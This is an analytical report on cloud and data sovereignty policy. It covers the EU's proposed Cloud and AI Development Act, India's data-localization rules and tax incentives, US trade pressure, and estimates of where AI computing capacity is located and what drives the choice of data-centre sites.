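These measures do not favour European owners as such. Member states would have to allocate land and other resources in the zones on non-discriminatory terms, so Microsoft or Amazon could build there too. The impact assessment projects that large cloud companies will account for 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. Tripling capacity could therefore put much more computing power on European territory but leave most of it under American control.

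### Four levels of assurance

The Act deals with control through four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The table summarises their main requirements from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Data and staff | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
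| 1 | Allowed, unless the home country makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them | Equipment and customer data stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise. Support staff may work abroad under safeguards | The provider's own assessment |
| 2 | Allowed if the provider shows that its foreign owner and that owner's government cannot access customer data, disrupt the service or impose their sanctions through it | All staff and support are in the EU | Independent audit |
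| 3 | Not allowed, except from countries that the Commission has approved | Staff are EU citizens | Independent audit |
| 4 | Not allowed, and no foreign company may effectively control the software's development | Sensitive data stays in the EU even if the public body would agree to move it | Independent audit and the highest cybersecurity certificate |

The level 1 condition on software flaws seems to be aimed at China, which since 2021 has required companies to report flaws to the government within 48 hours.

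Level 1 would require customer data, including the technical logs that a service generates, to stay in the EU by default. This is closer to data localization than anything in the GDPR. From level 2 up, nobody could use data generated by a public body's use of the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates.

The levels do not cover hardware, so a provider at level 4 could run entirely on Nvidia chips. The Act's definition of a cloud service covers the delivery of an AI model but not the model itself, so a European provider at level 4 could apparently host an American model if the developer were willing to hand over the weights.

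### How a public body would choose a level

Public bodies would have to use the level set for each activity. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would have to list the public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve "public order". The list would draw on defence, justice, policing and sectors such as energy and health. For each listed activity, the government would choose level 2, 3 or 4 after considering how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could cause. Activities not on the list would use level 1.

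The Commission would write the method for these assessments and could impose a different level if it disagreed with the result. A public body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so.

If a government assigned police evidence to level 3, a police force that wanted an AI assistant to search its evidence files could buy only a service listed at level 3 or 4 in a central EU register. A force using a cloud that Microsoft runs itself would have to move. It could stay only in exceptional cases, such as when no recognised service could do the job, a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or the cost would be disproportionate. These exceptions could matter a great deal in the first years, when the register is short.

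The Act would also require buyers to give credit for European technology and hardware in tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, but this credit could not be the deciding factor. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

### Which American providers could qualify

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably reach level 1 through their European subsidiaries, since they already have data centres in the EU. They would also have to keep logs and other technical data there.

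Level 2 is harder to predict. Because of the CLOUD Act, a provider would have to show that its American parent company has no practical way to obtain customers' files. A separate European subsidiary with its own staff and encryption keys might meet this test. The proposal casts doubt on the "sovereign" cloud services that foreign companies offer, on the ground that foreign law can still reach them. Running AI models makes this harder because a chip normally has to process prompts in readable form, so encrypting stored files is not enough. Chips that isolate data during processing reduce this problem.

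Much would depend on the auditors, whom the provider would choose and pay. The authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment, which is Ireland for several American companies, would then review the audit. Other countries' authorities could object, and the Commission would settle any remaining disputes.

For level 3, the Commission would first have to recognise the United States as an "associated" country. Article 18 requires such a country to meet six conditions. It needs an adequacy decision under the GDPR, an open cloud market and equal access to its public contracts for European providers. It must have no laws that give it access to data in conflict with the Data Act, that can force a provider to interrupt a service or apply foreign sanctions, or that withhold advanced technology. The United States would struggle to meet several of these conditions because of the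 CLOUD Act, its sanctions and its export controls. Its adequacy decision also covers only certified companies. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the UK, which look like stronger candidates.

American companies could still earn money at level 3 by licensing software to a European operator, as Google does with S3NS. The operator would have to block remote shutdown features, have the important code audited and keep a plan for switching to other software. Level 4 would probably rule out this arrangement too, because Google controls its software's development.

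### The Act's progress in Parliament and the Council

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, must both approve the Act. Each settles a position before they negotiate a final text. On November 18, 2026, EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, still listed the Act as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of Parliament wanted the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a legal analysis, predicts that the assurance levels will be one of the main points of dispute in the final negotiations.

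Most of the rules would apply a year after the Act enters into force. If that happened at the start of 2028, for example, the level requirements would begin in 2029, and some public bodies would still be changing providers in 2030.

### The arguments over the Act

CCIA, the technology trade association, calls the proposal discriminatory because it excludes companies based on where they are headquartered. Its press release, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), argues that neither the EU nor any major technology-producing country meets the conditions in Article 18. CCIA wants the EU to replace these conditions with technical security tests that any company can pass. It also warns that the rules could spread to banks and energy companies, since the Commission could require private companies in critical sectors to do similar assessments.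 Global Trade Alert classes four parts of the proposal as "likely harmful" to foreign suppliers.

The point about technical tests is only partly convincing. A test can show that a service is hard to hack, but a lawful order to its parent company is a separate risk that depends partly on who owns the service. The complaint about Article 18 is stronger. The EU has its own sanctions and export controls, and the proposal accepts foreign sanctions only where European law would also allow them.

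The Commission defends the rules mainly by arguing that foreign companies can still compete for most public contracts. Levels 1 and 2 are open to them, and the Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels. It justifies the stricter levels under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which lets members restrict access to contracts where necessary to protect public order. This probably explains why the risk assessments depend on "public order", a narrower idea than sovereignty.

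Critics on the other side complain mainly about that narrowness. Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Irion (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, that the Act will probably preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1 without any detailed assessment, and they think level 2 leaves room for American hyperscalers. They also fear that the common levels would limit what national governments may demand. This could matter in France, whose certificate limits foreign shareholdings to 39%, while the Act's test is only whether foreigners control the company.

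Warso and Irion want the Act to cover hardware and to ban providers from training AI on any customer data without the public body's permission. The current ban applies to data generated by use of the service and to AI operated by foreign companies. The audit annex is somewhat broader, since auditors are to look for contract terms covering all data the service processes, but its list of evidence is only indicative.

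If this estimate is right, CCIA's "shutdown" of the European market is unlikely. American companies could keep most public work at level 1 and compete for some at level 2. The most sensitive contracts would go to European-owned companies, many of which might still use American software.

Supporters point to Europe's dependence on American cloud providers. According to the impact assessment, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) notes that a similar estimate of 15%, from the market research firm Synergy, relies on undisclosed data and seems to leave out software sold as an online service. A stable share also means that European providers have grown as fast as the market since 2022. The Commission wants to double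 their share to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), European cloud providers told the Commission they liked the audits because they would end "sovereign-washing", the sale of foreign-controlled services as sovereign. The data-centre trade association EUDCA also welcomed the Act, mainly for its measures on building.

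### AI gigafactories and American chips

The EU is also helping to pay for large AI data centres. Its "AI factories" are public supercomputing sites that give researchers and companies access to AI chips. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for larger sites, called gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. The backers planned to buy at least 3 million chips in total. In January 2026 the Council changed the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, so that EuroHPC could support the gigafactories.

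One gigafactory would be big enough for frontier training. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, it could finish a frontier run in less than half the 47 days that the same number of H200s would need. Under the Cloud and AI Development Act, three or more member states could pool computing time for a frontier AI project, and the EU would at least match their contribution if it had the capacity.

The chips would almost certainly be American because, as the law firm Steptoe noted in May 2026, no European company can make AI chips comparable to Nvidia's. In the joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with Washington's to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The trade deal thus confirmed the EU's dependence on American hardware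 while the Commission was planning to make the EU less dependent on American clouds.

Under the US diffusion rule, since withdrawn, a single gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwells would have needed more than four times Poland's national allocation, unless a specially approved company ran it. The US government could bring back such a cap, and European ownership of the site would not protect it.

### What tariff pressure has changed

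The EU made its clearest concession on telecoms. In the August 2025 statement, it confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. The statement followed the trade truce that Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached at Turnberry in Scotland that July. The statement also committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but it included no promise about cloud providers.

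US pressure on other EU digital rules continued after the truce. In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hinted that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on looser EU digital regulation, which the EU saw as a breach of the deal, according to Steptoe. The Commission had opened its cloud investigations under the Digital Markets Act on November 18, shortly before Lutnick's remarks. On December 5 the member governments asked for common criteria for sovereign clouds that account for foreign laws with effects abroad. These steps suggest that Lutnick's offer did not change the EU's plans for cloud services.

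The Commission had planned to propose the Cloud and AI Development Act by early 2026 but postponed it more than once. Some of this may have been tactical, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the delay is that the Commission's internal quality reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the impact assessment a negative second opinion (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). The Commission resubmitted the assessment on April 30, the board approved it on May 8 while asking for more improvements, and the proposal appeared less than four weeks later.

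It is also hard to show that tariffs softened the text. The EU had dropped ownership rules from its certification scheme in 2024, before Trump returned to office, because its members disagreed about them. That disagreement and procurement law together could explain why the Act allows American companies at levels 1 and 2.

There is better evidence that American pressure hardened European attitudes, though not only through tariffs. In January 2026 Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs in a dispute over Greenland, and Steptoe reports that this increased public fears of an American "kill switch" for European technology. US sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague had a more direct effect, leading the court to give up American digital services and Amsterdam to begin looking for alternatives. The proposal's conditions on sanctions and service interruptions address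 this kind of event. But Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had already recommended the Act in a report on European competitiveness in September 2024, two months before Trump's re-election.

The Google fine and Trump's announcement of a trade investigation in July 2026 have not led the Commission to withdraw the Act. Steptoe expected the two sides to continue an indirect dispute, because Europe depends too much on American cloud and AI services to risk a full one. The European Parliament also has leverage through the conditions it added to the Turnberry deal, which include suspension if the United States does not carry out its side by the end of 2026 and expiry in December 2029.

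## India's payment-data rule, privacy law and data-centre incentives

India's central bank has required payment companies to store their Indian data in the country since 2018. The government proposed a similar but much wider rule for personal data, then dropped most of it. Since 2026 it has offered foreign cloud companies a long tax holiday for using Indian data centres. American companies and officials objected to the payment rule from the start, and digital trade is now one part of a tariff negotiation between India and the United States.

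### The Reserve Bank's order on payment data

On April 6, 2018, the Reserve Bank of India told payment companies to store all data about the systems they run "in a system only in India" and gave them six months to comply. The bank's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) cites the need for "unfettered supervisory access" to data held by the companies and their suppliers.

The Reserve Bank of India later published answers to companies' questions under the same title. The answers define the data broadly to include customers' names and phone numbers, account details, PINs and passwords, and the amount and time of each transaction. The order applies to all banks operating in India, and payment companies must make sure their contractors comply.

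Companies may still process payments abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. For cross-border payments, they may also keep a copy of the Indian part of the data abroad. They need the Reserve Bank's approval to share the data with a foreign regulator.

The 24-hour limit affects AI training much more than inference. A card network could apparently send an Indian transaction to a model in Virginia that checks it for fraud, then delete the record. But it could not collect a year of these records there to train a better model, so it would have to train on them in India.

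The Reserve Bank's order is stricter than its stated purpose requires. A complete copy of the data in India is enough to give supervisors access, and card companies lobbied in 2018 to be allowed to keep a second copy abroad. Deleting the foreign copy gives the Reserve Bank nothing more to inspect, though it leaves less for a foreign government to obtain.

### How the Reserve Bank enforced it

Card companies asked for more time, but the Reserve Bank kept its October 2018 deadline. Mastercard warned that removing Indian data from its servers in other countries could weaken security. Other objectors included Visa, PayPal, Amazon and the US government, according to East & Partners' *RBI Approves American Express Card Issuance in India* (2022). In June 2019 Reuters reported that Washington was considering limits on skilled-worker visas for countries that force foreign companies to store data locally.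 The State Department denied any such plan, and India kept the rule.

In 2021 the Reserve Bank barred three card companies from taking on new domestic customers because they had not complied.

| Company | Ban began | Ban ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | May 1, 2021 | August 24, 2022 | Almost 16 months |
| Diners Club | May 1, 2021 | November 2021 | About 6 months |
| Mastercard | July 22, 2021 | June 16, 2022 | Almost 11 months |

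The ban did not affect existing Mastercard customers, as the Reserve Bank of India (2021) said when it announced it. But it hurt the banks that issued the cards as well as Mastercard. RBL Bank, which issued most of its credit cards on Mastercard's network, was one of the hardest hit, according to BQ Prime's *RBI lifts restrictions on Mastercard in India*.

All three companies eventually complied. Retail Banker International's *RBI revokes American Express restrictions* reported that the head of American Express in India credited "significant local investments in technology, infrastructure, and resources" for the end of the company's ban. The order therefore brought some equipment to India. The Reserve Bank could enforce it because no company can run a payment system in India without the bank's authorisation.

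### From a localization bill to a permissive law

India was drafting a general privacy law at the same time. A 2018 draft by an expert committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna required companies to keep at least one copy of personal data on a server in India. They could process "critical" personal data only in India, and the government would decide which data was critical. The bill the government introduced in 2019 limited the copy requirement to sensitive data, such as health and financial records, but largely kept the rule on critical data.

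Technology companies "furiously resisted" the 2018 requirements, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. In December 2021, a parliamentary committee nevertheless recommended going further and making foreign companies bring to India copies of the sensitive data they already held abroad.

The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, citing the 81 amendments the committee had proposed, and promised a new legal framework. Foreign companies had wanted the localization clauses removed, but Indian start-ups had also complained about the cost of complying, so it is hard to say how much foreign pressure mattered.

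The next draft, in November 2022, dropped the copy requirement but allowed transfers only to countries on an approved list. Conventus Law describes critics' fears that this would disrupt global businesses until the government published the list. In March 2023 the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, confirmed that the government would instead allow transfers everywhere except to places it restricted (IAPP's *Minister confirms data transfer restrictions in India's draft data protection bill* (2023)).

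India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. Section 16 lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to countries it names. It also preserves any stricter Indian law, so the Reserve Bank's payment-data order still applies, as do similar rules for insurance records.

### What the 2025 rules bring back

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) restored the possibility that some companies will have to keep data in India. The government can designate a company as a "significant data fiduciary" based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the personal data it holds and the risks to national security and elections. Such a company must keep in India any personal data that the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with records of how that data moves through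 networks. The rules don't specify which types of data are covered, so the requirement could eventually apply to anything from a narrow set of health records to most of what a social media company holds.

Rule 15 lets the government set conditions on giving personal data to a foreign state or to anyone under its control. If India forbade such disclosures without its approval, American cloud companies could face the same conflict with the CLOUD Act that they face in China. Another rule lets the Indian government demand information from companies and forbid them from telling the people concerned if doing so could harm national security.

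Most of this is not yet in force:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reserve Bank order on payment data | In force since 2018 |
| Rules setting up the Data Protection Board, the new regulator | In force since November 2025 |
| Registration of "consent managers", which handle people's permissions for them | In force since November 2026 |
| Power to restrict transfers to named countries (section 16) | Due in mid-May 2027 |
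| Duty on large data holders to keep specified data in India (rule 13) | Due in mid-May 2027 |
| Conditions on access by foreign states (rule 15) | Due in mid-May 2027 |

In January 2026 the ministry proposed to technology companies that rule 15 and the provision on the localization committee take effect immediately, according to Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026). The ministry had apparently not made this change by September, when MYND Integrated Solutions' *Processing of personal data outside India* still gave May 13, 2027 as the start date for section 16.

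The new privacy law therefore does not yet require any company to keep data in India. Until the law takes full effect, rules from 2011 let a company send sensitive personal data abroad if the recipient protects it equally well and either the transfer is necessary for a contract or the person has agreed.

### Tax breaks and state incentives

India could once claim that a foreign cloud company had a taxable presence in the country because it used servers there, and then tax part of the company's profit from customers elsewhere. The February 2026 budget offered to remove this risk until 2047. Foreign companies could serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres without paying Indian tax on that income, but would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

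The budget also said tax officials would accept a profit of 15% on a data centre's costs if it belonged to an Indian company related to the foreign company. An Indian subsidiary that spent $100 million a year running servers for its American parent would pay tax on a profit of $15 million, and officials would not argue that the true figure was higher.

This incentive encourages foreign customers to send their data to India, which they will do only if they can get it back. The privacy Act helps because its transfer restrictions do not apply when a company in India processes data about people abroad under a contract with a foreign client.

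State governments compete for projects with cheap land and exemptions from stamp duty and electricity tax. Andhra Pradesh won Google's largest Indian project in 2025. Priyank Kharge, IT minister of the rival state of Karnataka, put Andhra Pradesh's incentives at 220 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion), which would be a sixth of Google's planned investment, though he had an interest in making the deal look extravagant.

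### The government's pool of AI chips

The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, subsidises access to AI chips that private companies own. Start-ups and researchers apply through a government portal, and the state pays up to 40% of the cost. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* that the scheme covers 34,381 chips from 14 providers.

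If all the chips matched an H200 and worked as one cluster, a frontier training run would take them about four and a half months, under the same assumptions as before. They cannot do this, because they are spread across 14 companies and some are slower. The whole pool would need roughly 50 to 80 megawatts, based on the power figures Syed and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100 servers. That is less than a tenth of the power planned for Google's campus.

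### The largest announced projects

| Company | Announced | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Google, with AdaniConneX and Airtel | October 2025 | $15 billion over five years, mainly for a campus of about 1 gigawatt in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion over four years, including new data centres in Hyderabad due to open in mid-2026 |
| Amazon | December 2025 | $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses, including online retail |
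| Adani | February 2026 | $100 billion by 2035 for data centres powered by renewable energy |
| Reliance | February 2026 | About $110 billion over seven years, including a site of several gigawatts at Jamnagar, Gujarat |
| OpenAI and Tata Consultancy Services | February 2026 | 100 megawatts at first, with an option to expand to 1 gigawatt |

India had only about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025. By the companies' own timetables, little of the new capacity would be running by the end of 2026. Reliance promised the first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar in the second half of that year. The amounts in the table are hard to total because they cover different periods and the projects may overlap. For example, Adani's data-centre company is also Google's partner in Visakhapatnam.

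### Tariffs and the trade talks

In August 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on many Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil, on top of a 25% "reciprocal" tariff. Neither tariff concerned data. India had already made its clearest digital concession by abolishing its 6% tax on online advertising sold by foreign companies, effective April 1, 2025, the day before Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs.

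The two governments agreed on a framework for an interim trade deal in February 2026. Trump removed the oil penalty, saying India had promised to stop buying Russian oil, though India had not publicly acknowledged such a promise, according to DGA Group's *U.S. and India Announce Framework for Interim Trade Agreement* (2026). The United States also agreed to cut the other tariff to 18%.

The Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) has several provisions that affect AI:

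- The two countries will "significantly increase" trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods, but the statement sets no quantity.
- India will end import licensing that delays or limits sales of American information technology. In 2023 it had introduced import controls on laptops and servers.
- They will cooperate on export controls.
- They will address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade and work towards digital trade rules in a later, broader agreement.

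India did not promise to change its privacy rules or the Reserve Bank's order. The White House first claimed in its fact sheet that India would remove its digital services taxes, but deleted the claim within days. The revised fact sheet, *The United States and India Announce Historic Trade Deal* (White House, 2026), mentions only a commitment to negotiate digital rules. El Salvador, by contrast, promised in a signed agreement to allow free transfer of data.

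Two weeks after the joint statement, the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for the 18% tariff. The statement allows either side to modify its commitments if the other changes its tariffs, and the two governments began to rework the deal in June (The New Indian Express' *India, US commence talks to rework trade pact amid tariff changes* (2026)). India then pulled back. Dhar (2026) found this surprising in *Why the India-US bilateral trade deal is on hold*, given India's earlier enthusiasm. Since late July, India's exports have faced the 10% forced-labour tariff, though about 45% of them, including smartphones and medicines, are exempt (IANS' *India in Lower Tier US Section 301 Tariffs* (2026)).

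On November 18 India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the talks were nearly complete but India could sign only once Washington had its new tariff system in place (webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026)). A week later USTR proposed the 25% tariff on India, or 17% with a deal. A US official said the new tariff would not be added to the forced-labour tariff (The Hitavada's *US proposes 25% tariffs on India* (2026)). India denied having excess manufacturing capacity and repeated that it wanted an early agreement.

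Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reported that Washington had assured India of lower tariffs than its competitors. A 17% tariff would leave India slightly better off than Bangladesh at 18% and Vietnam at 20%, but a 25% tariff would leave it worse off than Bangladesh, so Indian clothing exporters have a strong reason to want the deal. If India signs before USTR's hearings on January 25, 2027, it will commit itself before the rates are final.

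As of early December 2026, the interim agreement is unsigned and the February joint statement is the latest agreed text. American pressure has not yet changed any Indian rule on where data must stay.

India's need for American chips may give Washington more leverage than the tariffs do. A 1-gigawatt campus could hold hundreds of thousands of chips, several times the national allocation India would have had under the withdrawn diffusion rule. The November 2026 remote-access rule does not list India among the countries with a presumed risk of diversion. Indian companies can therefore apparently buy chips without the licence a Malaysian company needs, as long as they do not provide significant computing power to Chinese customers.

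### Did localization bring the data centres?

Payment records take up little space, so the Reserve Bank's order cannot explain much of India's data-centre boom, which supporters of localization sometimes credit to that policy. India's main instant-payment system, UPI, handles more than 20 billion transactions a month. At a generous 2 kilobytes each, a year's records would come to about 480 terabytes, which fits in a single rack of storage servers. Processing and backups need more equipment, but their power demand would be nowhere near a gigawatt.

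The timing of the privacy law does not explain the investments well either. India dropped its broad localization requirement in 2022, and the largest investments came three years later. However, a draft of the 2025 rules that included the clause on large data holders appeared in January 2025, before Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their plans. Some companies may have built data centres partly to protect themselves against that clause.

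Market size is a stronger explanation. India is one of the largest markets for AI services by number of users, and these companies would want capacity there under almost any data law. Google's plan also includes a new landing point for undersea cables. A site that only stored Indian data would have little use for more international cables, so Google probably expects to serve other countries from Visakhapatnam too.

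The tax holiday came two to four months after the three American companies' announcements, so it cannot have caused them, though the companies may have hoped for it. It could still affect how much they build and how much foreign work they move to India.

Power supply both helps and limits data-centre construction in India. Reliance and Adani own large energy businesses and can power their own sites. But the Indian grid depends heavily on coal, and Syed and colleagues estimate that running a cluster of 1,024 chips there would emit about 13,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 400 tonnes in Sweden. They also found that India's 271 data centres used about 150 billion litres of water in 2024, and the country has high water stress.

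Localization seems to matter most for closely regulated customers. OpenAI said its capacity with Tata would let it meet data residency and security requirements for government and other sensitive work. Banks that must keep records in India will also need some of the new capacity, but probably not most of it.

### Training or inference

Most of the announced capacity appears to be for inference (running trained models) and ordinary cloud services. OpenAI's stated reasons for using Tata's data centres, which include faster replies for Indian users, concern inference. Microsoft likewise promised to process Indian customers' requests to its Copilot assistant within the country.

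Some Indian companies do train models in India. The government gave the start-up Sarvam access to 4,096 H100 chips, and in February 2026 the company released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. An H100 has about the same peak speed as an H200, so training a frontier model on Sarvam's chips would take more than three years.

The largest planned sites could do much more. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to have 2.5 million Nvidia chips and 5 gigawatts of power, according to Syed and colleagues. At that ratio, a 1-gigawatt Indian campus could hold 500,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run in under ten days if the chips matched an H200 and sat close together. Whether companies use Indian sites this way will depend more on their own plans than on Indian data law, which does not restrict training on public web text. The tax holiday may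 not help, because it covers cloud services sold to customers, and a developer training its own model may not count as selling one.

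## Where large AI data centres are built, and what a tariff adds to the cost

The United States still hosts most of the world's AI computing power, though India's announced campuses are large. Companies pay similar prices for AI chips wherever they build, so they choose sites largely by how soon they can get electricity. A US duty on servers could change where they build, because it would raise equipment costs only in the United States.

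### Measuring compute by country

Governments rarely publish how many AI chips are on their territory, so researchers estimate the number from company announcements, news reports, building permits and satellite images. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, describes about 500 AI supercomputers (large clusters of AI chips) from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of that performance, up from 40% in 2019.

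That dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners disclose little, so China's share could be higher. The performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, so companies have probably installed most of today's compute since the dataset was compiled.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, put the EU's share at under 5%. All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to hold less computing power combined than one cluster that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

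Broader measures also count ordinary computing, such as web hosting and company databases. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from IDCA, an industry body, covers the electricity use of all data centres. The market research firm Synergy Research Group counts the capacity of hyperscalers' data centres.

| Measure | US share | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) | About 75% | Covers a small part of the total, and China discloses little |
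| Capacity of hyperscalers' data centres (Synergy, 2025) | 54% | Leaves out smaller operators and does not separate AI from other work |
| Electricity use of all data centres (IDCA, 2026) | 43% | Does not separate AI from other work |

The US lead is greater in AI than in computing generally. The figures for China are the least reliable. IDCA puts China at 8.5 of the world's 67.7 gigawatts, or 13%, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that China used about a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity.

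None of these measures separates training from inference, since the same chips can do both, but a site's size gives a rough indication of its use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data centre as large but no longer big enough for frontier training, so smaller sites must be used for inference, experiments or training non-frontier models. Most of the known sites above that size are American, so the US share of compute suited to frontier training is probably higher than its share of all AI compute.

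### Operating and announced capacity

Construction of large AI data centres lags far behind announcements. In June 2025 OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running about 100,000 of them on more than 200 megawatts. Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in AI gigafactories, but a year later nobody had started building one.

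The United States had about 4,000 data centres in operation in December 2025 and almost 3,000 more planned or under construction (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). The IEA's latest World Energy Outlook, summarised by Asianet Newsable in November 2026, projects that data centres will double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase. It also warns that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that companies will not build all of them.

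### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with investments of $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclose their chips, so the study uses investment as a rough substitute for compute.

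| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run relatively few projects, but they accounted for about 75% of the investment in projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify.

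The sample probably leaves out many ordinary commercial data centres because the search was for "sovereign" projects. US companies often run such centres, so leaving them out would make the US share look too low, while missing Chinese projects would make it look too high. The search also ended before the largest Gulf and Indian projects were announced.

The study combines its result with Synergy's to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. It adds the 54% in the United States to 48% of the rest, which gives 76%, or 80% for AI data centres. The estimate is rough because it applies findings from a patchy sample to all other countries, including China.

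The operators give Washington a way to regulate chips that have already left the United States. Other governments can insist on a domestic operator but may get a smaller or later project. About 12% of the projects were delayed or cancelled or had trouble finding customers, and the rate was 25% in France and the Netherlands, 27% in Ireland and 30% in Malaysia. Every AI project that disclosed its processors used American designs, so choosing a domestic operator would not remove the dependence on US chips.

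### The case for managed interdependence

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to models and applications. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, their joint report for the think tanks Brookings in Washington and CEPS in Brussels, recommends "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list what it depends on at each layer, decide where it can realistically reduce the risk, find several suppliers and partners, and use technical standards and public contracts to make switching easier.

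A country may have to give up some control to get advanced compute at home. Under a 2024 partnership in the UAE, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft controls its operation and must meet compliance obligations under an agreement between the US and UAE governments. This leaves many decisions about security and governance to an American company.

The survey supports the claim that full independence is not achievable. The advice to find several suppliers is harder to follow for AI chips, because Nvidia dominates the market and China has had few chips to spare. It works better for cloud services and software, where a ministry can require a contract that lets it move its data and models to another provider. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings and benefit when governments accept foreign providers. Brookings states in the report that donations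 did not influence its findings.

### What decides a site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The model covers construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over 12 years, and puts the total value of a US site at about $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss in value |
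|---|---|
| Operation starts a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Climate is hot rather than cool | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first of the ten countries for value and the United States second, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

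The results depend on many contestable assumptions and use mostly public data. The estimated times start only once a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, and they assume a favourable location, such as Texas, so they leave out much of the time a developer might spend persuading a town that opposes the project.

The grid is the main cause of delay in building large data centres. In the United States, a new power source took an average of five years to connect in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take more than two years to be delivered in North America. Some companies install gas turbines on site while they wait.

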